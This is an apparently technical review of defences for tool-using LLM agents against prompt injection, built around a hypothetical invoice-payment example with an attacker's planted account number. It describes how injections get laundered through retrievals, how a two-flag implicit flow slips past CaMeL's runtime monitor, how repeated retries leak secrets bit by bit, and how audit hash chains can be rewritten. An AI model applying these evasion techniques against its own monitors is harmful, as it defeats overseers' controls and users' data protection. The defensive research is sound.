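*Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph that links each argument to the user's request or to the tool calls that supplied it, and treats any source it can't identify as adversarial. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. If an email links to a web page and the agent takes an account number from that page, the count is two. *Agent-Sentry* treats a count of two or more as the signature of a laundered injection. An honest supplier's email that links to payment details on its website would produce the same count, so a high count is better evidence that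 a call needs checking than that it is an attack.

Some systems compare tool arguments with the user's request. IntentFlow, described in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), separates arguments that carry authority from ordinary content. It blocks an argument that carries authority unless its value matches a contract or appears in the request. Ordinary content may also come from documents.

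Matching text in this way can be too permissive. IntentFlow accepts even a fragment of the request, so a request that mentions manager@company.com would also authorise ager@company.com, which could belong to someone else. A hardened version requires each destination to match the complete destination identified from the request.

AuthorityFlow, the system in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026), tries to reconstruct how the agent arrived at each value. It identifies the facts needed to derive the value, including intermediate ones, and links each fact to the passage that supports it. An account number therefore can't pass just because the same digits appear somewhere in the conversation.

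SPA wouldn't have to reconstruct this history, because its plans already show which step created each value. Girrens and Wang leave separate requirements for each argument to future work.

A check is useful only if the tool receives the values that passed it. IntentFlow computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the approved tool name and arguments. It computes the hash again just before the call and stops if the two don't match. Without the second hash, another part of the system could change an account number after the check but before the payment.

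### The branch that doesn't run

A program's decision can reveal private data even when none of the arguments contain it. Programmers call this an implicit flow, and the message to Dana is a simple case. A monitor can detect it during a run by raising the program-counter label when the program enters a branch that depends on private data. But this method misses some flows, because a secret can also affect a program by preventing a step from running.

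The two-flag program described earlier, from Garby and colleagues, shows how this happened in CaMeL. The problem is much older than language models. Fenton described it in 1974, and Denning rewrote it as ordinary code in 1976. With the variable names from the LLMbda paper, the program looks like this:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp = False
if tmp:                  rich = False
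if rich:                 send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

If the third line sent the email directly, CaMeL would block it because the decision to send would depend on the balance, which is secret. The two flags hide that dependence. The table shows both possible runs under a monitor that changes labels only in branches the program takes.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below the threshold |
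|---|---|---|
| Set both flags | Both are true and public | Both are true and public |
| Test the balance | `tmp` becomes false and secret | The program skips the assignment; `tmp` stays true and public |
| Test `tmp` | The program skips the assignment; `rich` stays true and public | `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| Test `rich` | The program sends the email | The program sends nothing |

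In both runs, `rich` ends up marked public even though its value depends on the balance, because each run skips an assignment that would have marked a flag as secret. The monitor therefore doesn't block the email in the first run, and the outsider can tell which run took place by whether the email arrives.

Checking both branches in advance closes this gap. Whether the program changes `tmp` depends on a secret, so the checker marks `tmp` as secret after that line, whether or not the line would run. It marks `rich` as secret after the next test for the same reason. The email depends on `rich`, so the checker rejects the program whatever the balance is.

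SPA's scope rules already exclude this program, so a condition can affect later steps only by causing the run to fail. VerifyPlanIFC checks every step in both branches with the raised program-counter label, including steps that won't run.

LLMbda has to run code that a model may write during a run, so it can't always check both branches of a conditional beforehand. Its no-high-upgrade rule stops a program from changing public state inside a branch that depends on a secret. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program prompts a model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tries to send the model a message that *x* is true. LLMbda stops the run because the conversation is still public. Marking the conversation as secret wouldn't be enough, since it would stay public in a run where the secret was false.

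This leaves a smaller leak. The program stops if the secret is true and continues if it is false, so an observer who can tell whether it stopped learns one bit. Most systems of this kind tolerate a one-bit leak. The leak becomes serious when something outside the monitor can restart the program repeatedly and get a new bit each time.

### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

FIDES and LLMbda aim for different guarantees about secrets, and LLMbda's is a form of noninterference. In its simplest form, noninterference means that if two runs start with the same public data but different secrets, an observer who sees only public results can't tell the runs apart. The same definition works for integrity, where changing the untrusted inputs must not change any result labelled as trusted.

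FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It also compares runs with different secrets, but it holds the sequence of tool calls fixed. If *g* represents the combined effect of one sequence of calls on the stored data, then for any two initial states *d*₁ and *d*₂:

d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

The symbol =_L means that the two states have the same public data. The definition requires the same calls to have the same public effects whatever the secrets are. It doesn't cover whether the secrets affected which calls the agent made.

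The message to Dana shows how explicit secrecy differs from noninterference. One possible sequence of actions pays the invoice and sends her a fixed message, and the other does neither. Both satisfy explicit secrecy because, within each, Dana sees the same thing whatever else the mailbox contains. But private mail determines which sequence runs, and Dana can tell which one ran by whether she gets a message, so the agent violates noninterference.

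FIDES would usually block this message because the planner's context is private. But if the planner had stored the message in a variable before it inspected anything, the variable would still be public. The rule that Costa and colleagues tested for direct messages would then allow the message, because the confidentiality policy checks the label of the information sent, not the label of the decision to send it.

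They chose the weaker guarantee because they considered noninterference too restrictive for an agent. They say that under noninterference, an agent that had called a tool that might read secrets could essentially no longer call any tool that might have public effects. For example, an agent that searched a private mailbox couldn't then post even a harmless public message. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise.

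This argument is strongest for an agent loop. FIDES's planner chooses each call after earlier results have arrived, so it is hard to show that a private result didn't influence a later call or the decision not to make one. SPA's conditions show which steps depend on private data, and its checker can lower the program-counter label again after the condition. SPA can therefore account for private data's influence on decisions without banning every later public message, although Girrens and Wang don't state a noninterference theorem for it.

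Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest when a program can easily turn data into decisions. Each decision may reveal only one bit, but an agent can make many, and nine yes-or-no tests can identify any whole number of pounds from 0 to 511. If each test determined whether the agent sent a fixed public message, an outsider could work out the amount on a private invoice without receiving it in any argument. An attacker would still have to get the agent to run those tests, which is difficult if the planner never reads untrusted text. However, a faulty plan could leak the amount without an attacker's help.

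Noninterference is also harder to define for agents than for ordinary programs, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the possible results. Costa and colleagues instead assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

LLMbda's guarantee is also "termination-insensitive", meaning that it allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability. With one secret, the program prints the answer. With another, it prints "yes" but stops before finishing, without printing anything, when the answer is "no". The guarantee permits this difference because the results would be identical if the program always finished. It also limits the statistical distance between the results, which runs from 0 to 1, to at most the average of the two probabilities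 of not finishing. In this example, that limit is (0 + ½) / 2 = ¼, which is also the actual distance.

SPA leaks information in a similar way when a step fails. Suppose a plan runs a step on private mail and then sends Dana a fixed message. The message passes SPA's checks because its text and program-counter label are both public. But SPA ends the request if the earlier step fails, so if the message arrives, Dana can infer that the step succeeded. If the step fails only when the mailbox contains no invoice, she also learns that it contains one.

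## Refused calls, retries and approved exceptions

When SPA rejects the Acme plan, the request ends. The user gets a failure response, and the planner gets no second attempt. Girrens and Wang designed SPA to fail closed, meaning it stops without acting whenever a check fails. The rule also applies while a plan is running, so a missing field or a failed tool ends the request too.

Stopping a plan doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. If a looser policy let the Acme payment through and the messaging service then failed, SPA would keep no receipt, because it stores results only after a request succeeds. If the user repeated the request, the next planner would have no record of the payment, and its plan could pay Acme again. The payment tool would need its own way to detect a duplicate payment.

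SPA fails closed except when displaying text, where it redacts forbidden items and shows the rest. The redactions themselves can reveal private information. Suppose the Acme agent's output appears on a shared office screen that may show only public text. Both branches of the plan depend on private mail, so SPA would redact everything they display, including the fixed wording. But the branch that pays displays two items and the other displays one, so someone who knew the plan could count the redaction markers and tell whether the agent had paid.

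### Carrying on after a refusal

FIDES checks each call separately, so a refusal blocks only that call and the planner can keep working. The runtime can return a notice of the refusal instead of the tool's result, and the planner can look for another way to finish. In the Acme request, retrying the payment wouldn't help, because the planner's context would still be untrusted. The planner could still tell the user that the payment needs their attention.

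In the default mode that He and colleagues tested, Soteria's executor receives the reason for a refusal, along with the plan's remaining steps and their guards. If none of those steps is possible, the executor falls back on its own reasoning. When the verifier could prove only some of the rules for a plan, the prompt also lists the unproved ones so that the executor can try to avoid breaking them.

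Soteria's strict mode treats a tool that fails to run differently from one that returns a forbidden result. After a network timeout, the model gets the error and may try again from the same state. Retrying is harmless for a mailbox search but risky for a payment, because the bank may have processed the first request before the connection dropped.

A runtime can also ask a person to approve a tool call. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* describes an open-source system of the same name by the security engineer Niels Provos. An agent writes code that runs in an isolated environment, and every tool call in that code goes to a separate trusted process, which allows it, denies it or escalates it to a human.

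IronCurtain has fixed rules that always deny access to protected files, such as its own policy and audit logs, and reject unknown tools. For other calls, it checks each argument separately and applies the most restrictive result to the whole call. If its rules allowed the account in the Acme payment but escalated the amount, the payment would wait for a person's approval. If they denied either argument, IronCurtain would refuse the payment without asking anyone.

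The user writes IronCurtain's policy in plain English, and a language model translates it into rules. Further automated steps generate test cases, compare the rules with the original text and revise them. Whether a payment needs a person's approval therefore depends on how well the translation captured what the user meant. Provos describes the system as an early research effort.

### How retries can leak data

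A refusal can reveal private information to the planner. For example, a program might try to email an outsider only when the user's bank balance is above a threshold. A monitor can block the email, but the refusal still shows the planner that the balance is above the threshold.

Garby and colleagues accept a leak of one bit per run but criticise CaMeL for letting it repeat. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels, but the loop that reruns failed code is ordinary Python outside the interpreter. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though it depends on errors from the previous one. A program that tested a different threshold each time could identify any whole-pound balance from £0 to £1,023 in ten attempts.

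CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this leak, but Garby and colleagues point out that censoring them gives no formal guarantee. A retry limit would cap the total amount leaked, since an attempt that reveals only whether it succeeded can leak at most one bit.

The timing of the feedback matters as much as the number of attempts. An error during the run can reveal the contents of an email that a tool has opened. SPA's label checker and Soteria's verifier can examine a plan before any tool has run. A rejection at that point depends on the plan and the policy, so it can't reveal what the email contains.

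SPA avoids both kinds of feedback by planning only once. The case for planning once is strong when errors occur after tools have returned data. It is weaker when SPA rejects a plan before then, because retries would mainly be dangerous if the rules had gaps, as in Soteria, or if a malicious tool description could influence every new plan.

SPA's strictness greatly reduces the number of tasks it completes. When Girrens and Wang switched off the label checks, about 81% of runs on the original AgentDojo tasks reached execution. With the checks on, about 37% did, and the checks stopped about 53%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

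The experiment never let the planner try again, so these figures don't show how much of the loss comes from planning only once. A retry could fix a plan that put a harmless message in the wrong branch. But the label checks typically rejected plans for passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted inputs, and rewriting the plan won't help if the user's task requires that flow. Retries might help more with the roughly one in five runs that stopped before execution even without label checks.

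### Practising on invented data

Garby and colleagues found a way to keep retries without feeding real data back to the planner. Their LLMbda agent, Randori, takes its name from a form of free sparring in martial arts. It first practises on an invented set of accounts and transactions:

1. The planner writes a program for the user's task.
2. The agent runs the program on the invented data. Reading a file always returns the same placeholder text, and a payment leaves the accounts unchanged.
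3. If the program fails, the planner sees the error and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
4. The planner writes a final version, which the agent runs on the real data.

The planner can safely see errors from practice runs because the practice data contains no private information or outside text. Practice payments also have no real effect, so a retry can't repeat a real payment. With CaMeL, a program could fail after changing something, and the retry could repeat the change.

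Practice catches only some mistakes. It could reveal that an Acme planner had used the wrong field name, but not that a real invoice had an unexpected layout. Randori also doesn't raise label errors during practice, so a plan may run without errors on invented data and then fail at the payment in a real run. Garby and colleagues suggest checking labels during practice.

### Endorsement and declassification

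If the policy forbids a task, neither retries nor practice can complete it, so someone has to make an exception. Endorsement explicitly raises the trust recorded for a value, and declassification explicitly widens the set of people who may see it.

LLMbda has an operation called `endorse`, which takes a value and a target label. It leaves the value itself unchanged and gives the result this label:

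pc ⊔ (C(value), I(target))

An endorsed value takes its integrity from the target label and its confidentiality from the original value. LLMbda then adds the restrictions of the program-counter label, *pc*. For example, endorsing an amount from a private, untrusted email makes it trusted but keeps it private, and a program cannot use `endorse` to make a secret password public.

The program-counter label also prevents untrusted code from making data trusted. If an attacker gets an agent to run code built from an untrusted web page, and that code contains an `endorse` instruction, the code runs with an untrusted program-counter label, so everything it endorses remains untrusted. This protection fails if the agent endorsed the web page's text before turning it into code.

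Garby and colleagues offer an optional version of `endorse` to prevent such chains. It marks each endorsed value, and the mark passes to anything computed from that value. LLMbda stops any program that tries to endorse a marked value. The option also prevents generated code from using the ordinary `endorse`, which would bypass the rule.

Their main theorem about endorsement is that it can't weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Swapping integrity and confidentiality in the theorem would give the matching result for declassification, that declassifying a value can't make it more trusted. But each version protects only the property that its operation doesn't change, so a program that used both operations would need a further argument. The Acme request needs both.

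### Exceptions for small values

FIDES can make exceptions without a separate endorsement step, because its policies may accept untrusted values of small types, such as Booleans. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer can't tell whether a value admitted this way was an intended exception or a real leak. They also note that the FIDES evaluation didn't use this option.

An explicit operation for changing a value's label makes the exception visible in the program. The runtime can log the value, its old and new labels, the step, and the person or rule that authorised the change. A reviewer can then examine the exceptions without working out which ordinary checks were looser than usual.

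LLMbda can limit an endorsement to small values too. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent replies to an email and puts the email's category in the subject line. The mail tool requires a trusted subject, but a quarantined model chose the category after reading untrusted text. The agent can endorse the category if it appears on a fixed list. An attacker can then influence which category the agent uses but can't write their own subject.

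The order of operations is important. The first version below works, and the second doesn't:

```
works:  copy = endorse(category)
        if copy is on the list, use copy
        otherwise, use category, which is still untrusted

fails:  if category is on the list, use endorse(category)
```

The first version endorses a copy of the category, then tests that copy and uses it only if it matches the list. The second version tests the untrusted category before endorsing it. That test gives the branch an untrusted program-counter label, so the endorsement inside it has no effect. The list must be fixed in advance, because an attacker who could add to it could get any text endorsed. Garby and colleagues haven't yet proved a formal limit on how much information this method lets through.

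Account numbers and amounts are too varied for such a list, but Randori's planner can endorse them. It writes its endorsements before it reads any outside data, so an email can't add one to the plan. However, the planner may endorse too much. In the Acme request, it could endorse the account printed on the invoice, and the attacker's account would then pass as trusted. Two attacks on Randori succeeded because the planner had endorsed a file's contents.

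Garby and colleagues justify such endorsements by pointing to the user's request. A user who says "pay the bill in this file" has told the agent to rely on the file. The endorsement records that decision but doesn't make the file more reliable.

### Completing the invoice request

The Acme user asked for payment to the saved account, so the plan needs to endorse the amount but not the account on the invoice. The following steps extend the constructed example. SPA has no approval steps, and Girrens and Wang leave endorsement to future work.

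1. The interpreter searches the mail, extracts the amount and looks up Acme's saved account.
2. It asks the user to approve £420 for a payment to the account ending 2207. If the user agrees, it endorses the amount.
3. It compares the amount with £500 and stores the answer as a separate value.
4. It asks whether Dana may learn that the user has paid Acme's latest invoice. If the user agrees, it declassifies the answer from step 3.
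5. If the amount is under £500, it pays Acme and tells Dana.

The table shows how the two approvals affect the labels and the checks.

| | No approval | User approves the amount | User also approves telling Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, £420 | private, untrusted | private, trusted | private, trusted |
| Answer to "under £500?" | private, untrusted | private, trusted | public, trusted |
| Payment | refused | allowed | allowed |
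| Fixed message to Dana | refused | refused | allowed |

After the first approval, the payment passes because both the amount and the decision to pay are trusted. The message still fails because the decision to send it depends on private mail. The interpreter has to declassify the answer that determines whether Dana gets a message. Declassifying the message's wording wouldn't help, since the planner wrote it and it was already public. If the message also quoted the £420, the amount would need declassifying too.

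Both approvals must come before the branch. Inside the branch, the program-counter label would already be untrusted and private, so neither operation could give its result a less restrictive label. The drawback is that if the invoice were for £600, the plan would prompt the user to approve an amount that it was never going to pay.

The user's original request said to tell Dana. A deployer could treat this as permission to declassify the result, which would make the second question unnecessary. But the planner would then decide how much the permission covered, since "tell Dana" might mean that she may know only about the payment or also the amount.

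### What an approval should cover

The user needs to see "£420" and "account ending 2207", since nobody can sensibly approve handles such as `amount` and `payee`. Soteria's strict mode prepares a call with its arguments filled in and runs the tool only after a separate approval step, which can inspect the exact values. If a change to the payee list alters the account number while the user is deciding, the runtime should ask for approval again. It could detect the change with a hash of the approved call, like the one IntentFlow uses.

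The approval should also name the tool. A user who approves one payment of £420 hasn't approved a monthly payment of the same amount. LLMbda's `endorse` doesn't make this distinction, because it changes the label on the value. Once the amount is trusted, any later step in the program can pass it to any tool that accepts trusted inputs. To allow only one payment, the runtime would have to tie the approval to a particular step as well as change the label.

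An approval should expire when its plan ends. Otherwise, someone could send another £420 invoice next week, and a new plan might reuse the old approval. If a plan pays several invoices in a loop, the user should either see the full list of payments before approving them together or approve each one separately.

Even a precise approval doesn't prove the invoice is real. The user may agree to pay £420 without noticing that the account printed on the invoice ends in 9931. Showing both account numbers would help, but showing the invoice's full text would let the attacker explain the difference away.

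Frequent questions may also make users less careful. Costa and colleagues warn that approval prompts can lead to confirmation fatigue and social engineering. This is plausible, but AgentDojo can't test it because no one approves or refuses calls in its simulated tasks. Help Net Security gives no figures for how often IronCurtain consults a person or how often that person decides correctly.

SPA's label checks stopped about 53% of runs on AgentDojo. If SPA asked for approval instead of ending those runs, it would interrupt the user at least once in about half of all requests. Real users' requests may differ from AgentDojo's tasks, but a deployer with a similar policy couldn't assume that approval requests would be rare. Garby and colleagues report that the developers of TypeGuard, another system that enforces information-flow policies, also suggest user confirmation for tasks that no secure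 policy would allow. How well confirmation would protect users depends on how carefully they still read the questions after answering dozens of them.

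## Recording every executed step

After a payment, someone may need to find out which rule allowed it, who approved it and where the account number came from. A model can't answer these questions reliably, because it may misreport what it read or why it acted. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) therefore have ordinary code write every record to a store the agent can't change.

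### What a record contains

Shah and Kathrotia propose one record format for every transfer of data in an agent system. The record below adapts that format to a plan interpreter and covers the payment in the hypothetical Acme example. All the identifiers are invented.

```json
{"number": 10,
 "kind": "intent",
 "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
 "plan": "plan-7c1e",
 "policy": "policy-v12",
 "step": "pay",
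 "tool": "send_payment",
 "arguments": {
   "account": {"ref": "payee.account", "from_record": 6,
               "label": "private, trusted", "digest": "b20f"},
   "amount":  {"ref": "amount", "from_record": 7,
               "label": "private, trusted", "digest": "64d8"}},
 "pc_label": "private, trusted",
 "rule": "send_payment requires trusted inputs",
 "decision": "allowed",
 "action_id": "acme-pay-1"}
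```

The record identifies the plan and the policy version because both may have changed by the time anyone reads the log. Each argument references a variable and the record that produced it. The digest is a hash of the value, so an auditor who has the amount can confirm that the runtime sent it, but the record doesn't contain the amount.

The table shows the log of the whole run. The user approves the £420 payment but, when asked, declines to let Dana learn about it.

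| No. | Event | Inputs and their labels | Decision or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intent: search the mail | "Acme invoice" (public, trusted) | allowed |
| 2 | Result of 1 | | `mail` (private, untrusted) |
| 3 | Intent: extract the invoice details | `mail` (private, untrusted) | allowed |
| 4 | Result of 3 | | `invoice` (private, untrusted) |
| 5 | Intent: look up the saved payee | "Acme" (public, trusted) | allowed |
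| 6 | Result of 5 | | `payee` (private, trusted) |
| 7 | Approval: endorse the amount | `invoice.amount` (private, untrusted) | user agrees; `amount` (private, trusted) |
| 8 | Comparison with 500 | `amount` (private, trusted) | `under_500` (private, trusted) |
| 9 | Approval: declassify `under_500` | `under_500` (private, trusted) | user declines |
| 10 | Intent: pay | `payee.account` and `amount` (both private, trusted) | allowed |
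| 11 | Result of 10 | | `receipt` (private, trusted) |
| 12 | Message to Dana | fixed text (public, trusted); program-counter label private, trusted | refused: messages may depend only on public data |
| 13 | End of request | | failed at record 12, after a payment |

Record 12 has no matching result because the runtime never called the messaging tool. Without that record, an auditor couldn't tell whether the policy had blocked the message or the planner had left it out. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that records every decision about a tool call, including refusals, with a reason such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member`.

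Records 11 and 13 also help prevent the duplicate payment described earlier. SPA risks paying twice because it keeps no results from a failed request, but a runtime with this log could find record 11 and avoid paying the invoice again.

In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The study ran these logs through a monitor that checked rules about the order of events, and the monitor's general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Shah and Kathrotia's own format also counts how often the runtime has used each approval, because otherwise an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use one approval for several payments.

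### Writing before and after each call

If the runtime wrote a single record after each call, a crash during a payment could leave no trace of it. The runtime should therefore write the intent first, make the call, and then write the result. What an auditor can conclude about the Acme payment depends on which records survive:

| Records in the log | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Neither 10 nor 11 | The runtime didn't send the payment. |
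| 10 only | The runtime allowed the payment and may have sent it. The bank may have received nothing, may still be processing the payment, or may have completed it. |
| 10 and 11 | The runtime sent the payment and received this result. |

The first conclusion holds only if the intent record reaches permanent storage before the call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a design that counts a record as written once the operating system has accepted it. Such a record survives if the agent program crashes, but a power cut could still erase it. After a crash, the design labels an unfinished call "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Some calls that never started get the same label, which is safe but makes someone check for an effect that can't exist.

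To check whether a step took effect, the runtime has to query the external system that carried it out, such as a bank. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much difference this makes. Xu built an agent runtime that changed records in a separate database, and crashed it after a change had taken effect but before the runtime had recorded its completion. The database recognised repeated requests by their identifiers, so it never applied a change twice. But the outcome remained ambiguous after all 100 crashes when the runtime couldn't query the database, and after none when it could.

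The Acme payment needs a bank that recognises `acme-pay-1` if the runtime sends it again and can report whether it has already processed that payment. Xu's database supported both because Xu designed it to. If a bank supports neither, the runtime can never tell from record 10 alone whether the money moved.

These protections slowed Xu's runtime to about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. The full runtime marked an action as complete only if it had stored evidence, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The study is a single-author preprint that reuses 24 constructed cases, so its speed figures may not apply to other systems.

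The runtime also needs a rule for what to do while a call's outcome is unknown. In *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), the runtime stops by default until the operator resolves the outcome. If the operator abandons the uncertain attempts and runs them again, each crash can duplicate no more effects than there were calls in progress, which for the Acme plan means at most one extra payment.

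Letting a model handle recovery from a partial execution is risky. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which agents continued after a confirmed partial execution. About one in four continuations left a task violation.

The intent record doesn't authorise a retry either. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) distinguishes saved progress, permission to make a call, evidence of the call's effect and permission to settle an uncertain outcome. Record 10 shows that the policy allowed the payment at 09:14. If the user withdraws approval at 09:20, a runtime that restarts at 09:30 shouldn't send the payment, even if the bank confirms that it never received the first attempt.

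### Detecting changes to the log

Someone with access to the log could change it afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable by including each record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value in place of the previous hash. The log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". Its verifier recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first record that doesn't match.

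Suppose Dana complains that nobody told her about the payment, and someone changes record 12 from "refused" to "allowed" to make it look as if the agent had sent the message. With invented hashes shortened to four characters, the end of the original chain looks like this:

| Record | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Payment result | 51c9 | a83e |
| 12. Message to Dana | a83e | 07bd |
| 13. End of request | 07bd | 9f60 |

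The altered text of record 12 gives the hash e214, which doesn't match the stored 07bd. If the person also replaces the stored hash with e214, record 13 still lists 07bd as the previous hash, so the verifier finds a mismatch there. But if they recalculate every hash from record 12 onwards, the chain is valid again. The only remaining sign is the log's final hash, which has changed from 9f60 to, say, 3ac5, and nobody can notice this without an outside copy of 9f60.

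Deleting records 12 and 13 is even easier. The opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always shorter (*BioFirewall*, 2026). An auditor needs an independent copy of both the latest hash and the number of records. Chaining with a secret key also stops someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key, though not an administrator who has both write access and the key.

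The runtime can send the latest hash to a separate service, but a thief or a dishonest administrator can still remove any entries written since the last copy. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar log for robots, suggests that high-risk systems copy the hash after every privileged action. For the Acme plan, the runtime could copy it after the payment result and again after the refused message.

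Techniques for protecting logs against tampering are old. *VCT* (2026) describes a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that changes the key as the log grows, so an attacker who breaks into the machine can't alter earlier entries undetected. Few agent systems seem to have adopted such protections. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agent runs and found that the descriptions of the logging systems it compared didn't report any protection against tampering. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection for the records.

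Chaining records adds little overhead. In tests by Shah and Kathrotia, chained records averaged 524 bytes, and writing one typically took 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds. But a chain protects only what the runtime writes, so the hashes will still match if the interpreter records a false decision or skips a record.

### Replaying a run

An auditor can also check the log by running the plan again. Because the interpreter is deterministic, the runtime only has to save the inputs that could vary: the plan, the policy, the model's answers, the tool results, the user's approvals and any clock times the plan reads. During a replay, the interpreter runs the saved plan and uses the stored result of each tool or model call instead of making the call again. If its decisions differ from those in the log, the log, the stored values or the interpreter has changed.

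The interpreter needs the full email for this, because a digest can only confirm that a stored copy is the original. It also needs the quarantined model's original answer, because querying the model again might produce a different one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that answers from provider-hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The results of computer arithmetic can differ slightly with the order of operations, and providers process requests in batches of varying size.

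In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested replay on six recorded agent failures. A full replay made no model calls and produced identical results in 20 repetitions. Recording added 23 microseconds to each external call. The tests used simulated models, but this doesn't affect the replay itself, which reads stored answers.

Chronicle can also use stored results for some calls while running others with new code. A deployer who wanted to stop approving payments from mail could replay the Acme run with a new policy, using the stored invoice and payee. The replay would show whether the new policy refused the payment, without sending a real one.

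When a changed plan is replayed from a log, it may make a call that isn't in the log. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that such replays need an explicit rule for unmatched calls. The safest rule is for the interpreter to stop, because making the call for real could move money during a test.

The interpreter can therefore reproduce a run without repeating its effects. In a replay of the Acme run, `send_payment` returns the receipt from record 11 and sends nothing to the bank. In a live rerun, the interpreter searches the current mailbox and pays whatever invoice it finds, possibly for the second time. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that separates these uses. Some of its replay modes only inspect the record, while others run the original command again with stored model and tool results.

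Durable execution, a common way to recover long-running programs after a crash, replays recorded results to rebuild the program's progress, then makes real calls from where it stopped. *Nexus* (2026) notes that one such system, Dapr Workflow, reuses the results of completed tasks but may repeat a task that performs outside work. If the Acme runtime crashed after record 10, it could safely reuse the mail search and the payee lookup, but it would still have to check the payment with the bank. *L3M* (2026) stores each record before starting the action it authorises, but it has the same gap because an effect and the record of its result are still two operations.

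### Checking rules and tracing arguments

The runtime can also use its records to decide whether to allow the next call. Soteria keeps a provenance map, which records the tools behind each variable. When a variable holds a tool's result, the map lists that tool's name for it. When a plan calculates a variable from others, the map gives it all their entries and removes its old ones, unless its old value was part of the calculation. Constants have no entries.

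Here is how the map would change in a faulty Acme plan, if reading the invoice counts as a tool called `read_invoice`:

```
payee = get_saved_payee("Acme")     payee:   {get_saved_payee}
account = payee.account             account: {get_saved_payee}
account = invoice.account           account: {read_invoice}
```

One of He and colleagues' airline rules requires a refund amount to come from an earlier reservation lookup. A similar rule for the payment would be:

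∀*c*: send_payment. ∃*c′*: get_saved_payee. *c′*.result ⇝ *c*.account

The symbol ⇝ means the first value contributed to the second. A payment made after the plan's second line would satisfy the rule, and one made after the third would break it. Soteria's verifier calculates the map from the plan's text before execution. In the default mode, Soteria's monitor applies the same rules to the recorded calls during a run and traces the inputs back to their sources.

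A monitor's history and an auditor's log still need to contain different things. Soteria's monitor adds a call to its history only after the tool returns a result, so refused calls never appear there. That works for most rules about order, but it would be dangerous for a rule allowing only one payment per invoice. If the runtime crashed after record 10, a monitor restored from completed calls would count no payments and could allow another. The monitor should therefore count an intent without a result as a payment when enforcing such a rule.

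To trace an argument, an auditor follows the references backwards. The £420 in record 10 came from the approval in record 7, which endorsed a value from record 4. The quarantined model produced that value from the emails in record 2. The account number came from record 6, the result of looking up "Acme". The planner wrote that name in the plan, so the payment did not use the attacker's account.

Wang and colleagues describe such a history as a graph that connects values with the steps that used or produced them. They define nine kinds of connection and separate those a program can record from those that need a judgement. The interpreter can record that the quarantined model used the emails and generated the amount, but not that the amount depended on a particular email. To test that, an auditor would have to run the model again without the email and see whether the amount changed. If the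 model names an email as its source, Wang and colleagues count that as a self-report, the weakest kind of evidence.

They also distinguish both connections from support, where a source gives good reason for a claim or action. A forged invoice leaves a complete and accurate trail from the mailbox to the payment, but it doesn't justify the payment.

The runtime must create these references itself. In the monitoring study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text caused a simple check of data sources to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on source information inside the tool's output, where an attacker could write it. Linking each result to the call that produced it solved the problem.

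Shah and Kathrotia measured how much these links help by injecting faults into 120 agent runs. With their full records, a program found the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of runs. It found the step in 48.3% of runs without the links between inputs and outputs, and in 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. The researchers chose faults that closely match what their records cover, so unexpected failures would probably be harder to trace.

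### Secrets and planted text

A complete log contains all the data the labels were meant to protect. In *AgentLeak* (2026), sensitive data reached tool inputs or system logs, but not the answer shown to the user, in over 65% of test scenarios. A plan interpreter doesn't need to record the model's reasoning, as the logs in that benchmark did, but a log that supports replay must still contain the emails and account numbers.

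Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in an encrypted store with restricted access, and putting only references and keyed hashes in the main log. The key matters because short values are easy to guess. There are only 50,000 amounts from £0.00 to £499.99, so anyone with an ordinary hash of the Acme amount could hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this unless the person also has the key.

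The sequence of records reveals information even if the records contain no values. The payment in record 10 shows that the invoice was under £500, which the policy kept from Dana. If she could read the log, refusing the message would not stop her from learning this. The runtime should therefore give each record at least the restrictions of the program-counter label at that step, and hide the number of records from anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

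A user may also have the right to get old data deleted, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. Kodathala calculates each record's hash from its decisions and the digests of its contents, not from the encrypted contents. The system can therefore erase the contents and still verify the chain, and it records the erasure. Afterwards, an auditor can still confirm that a payment took place but can no longer replay the run.

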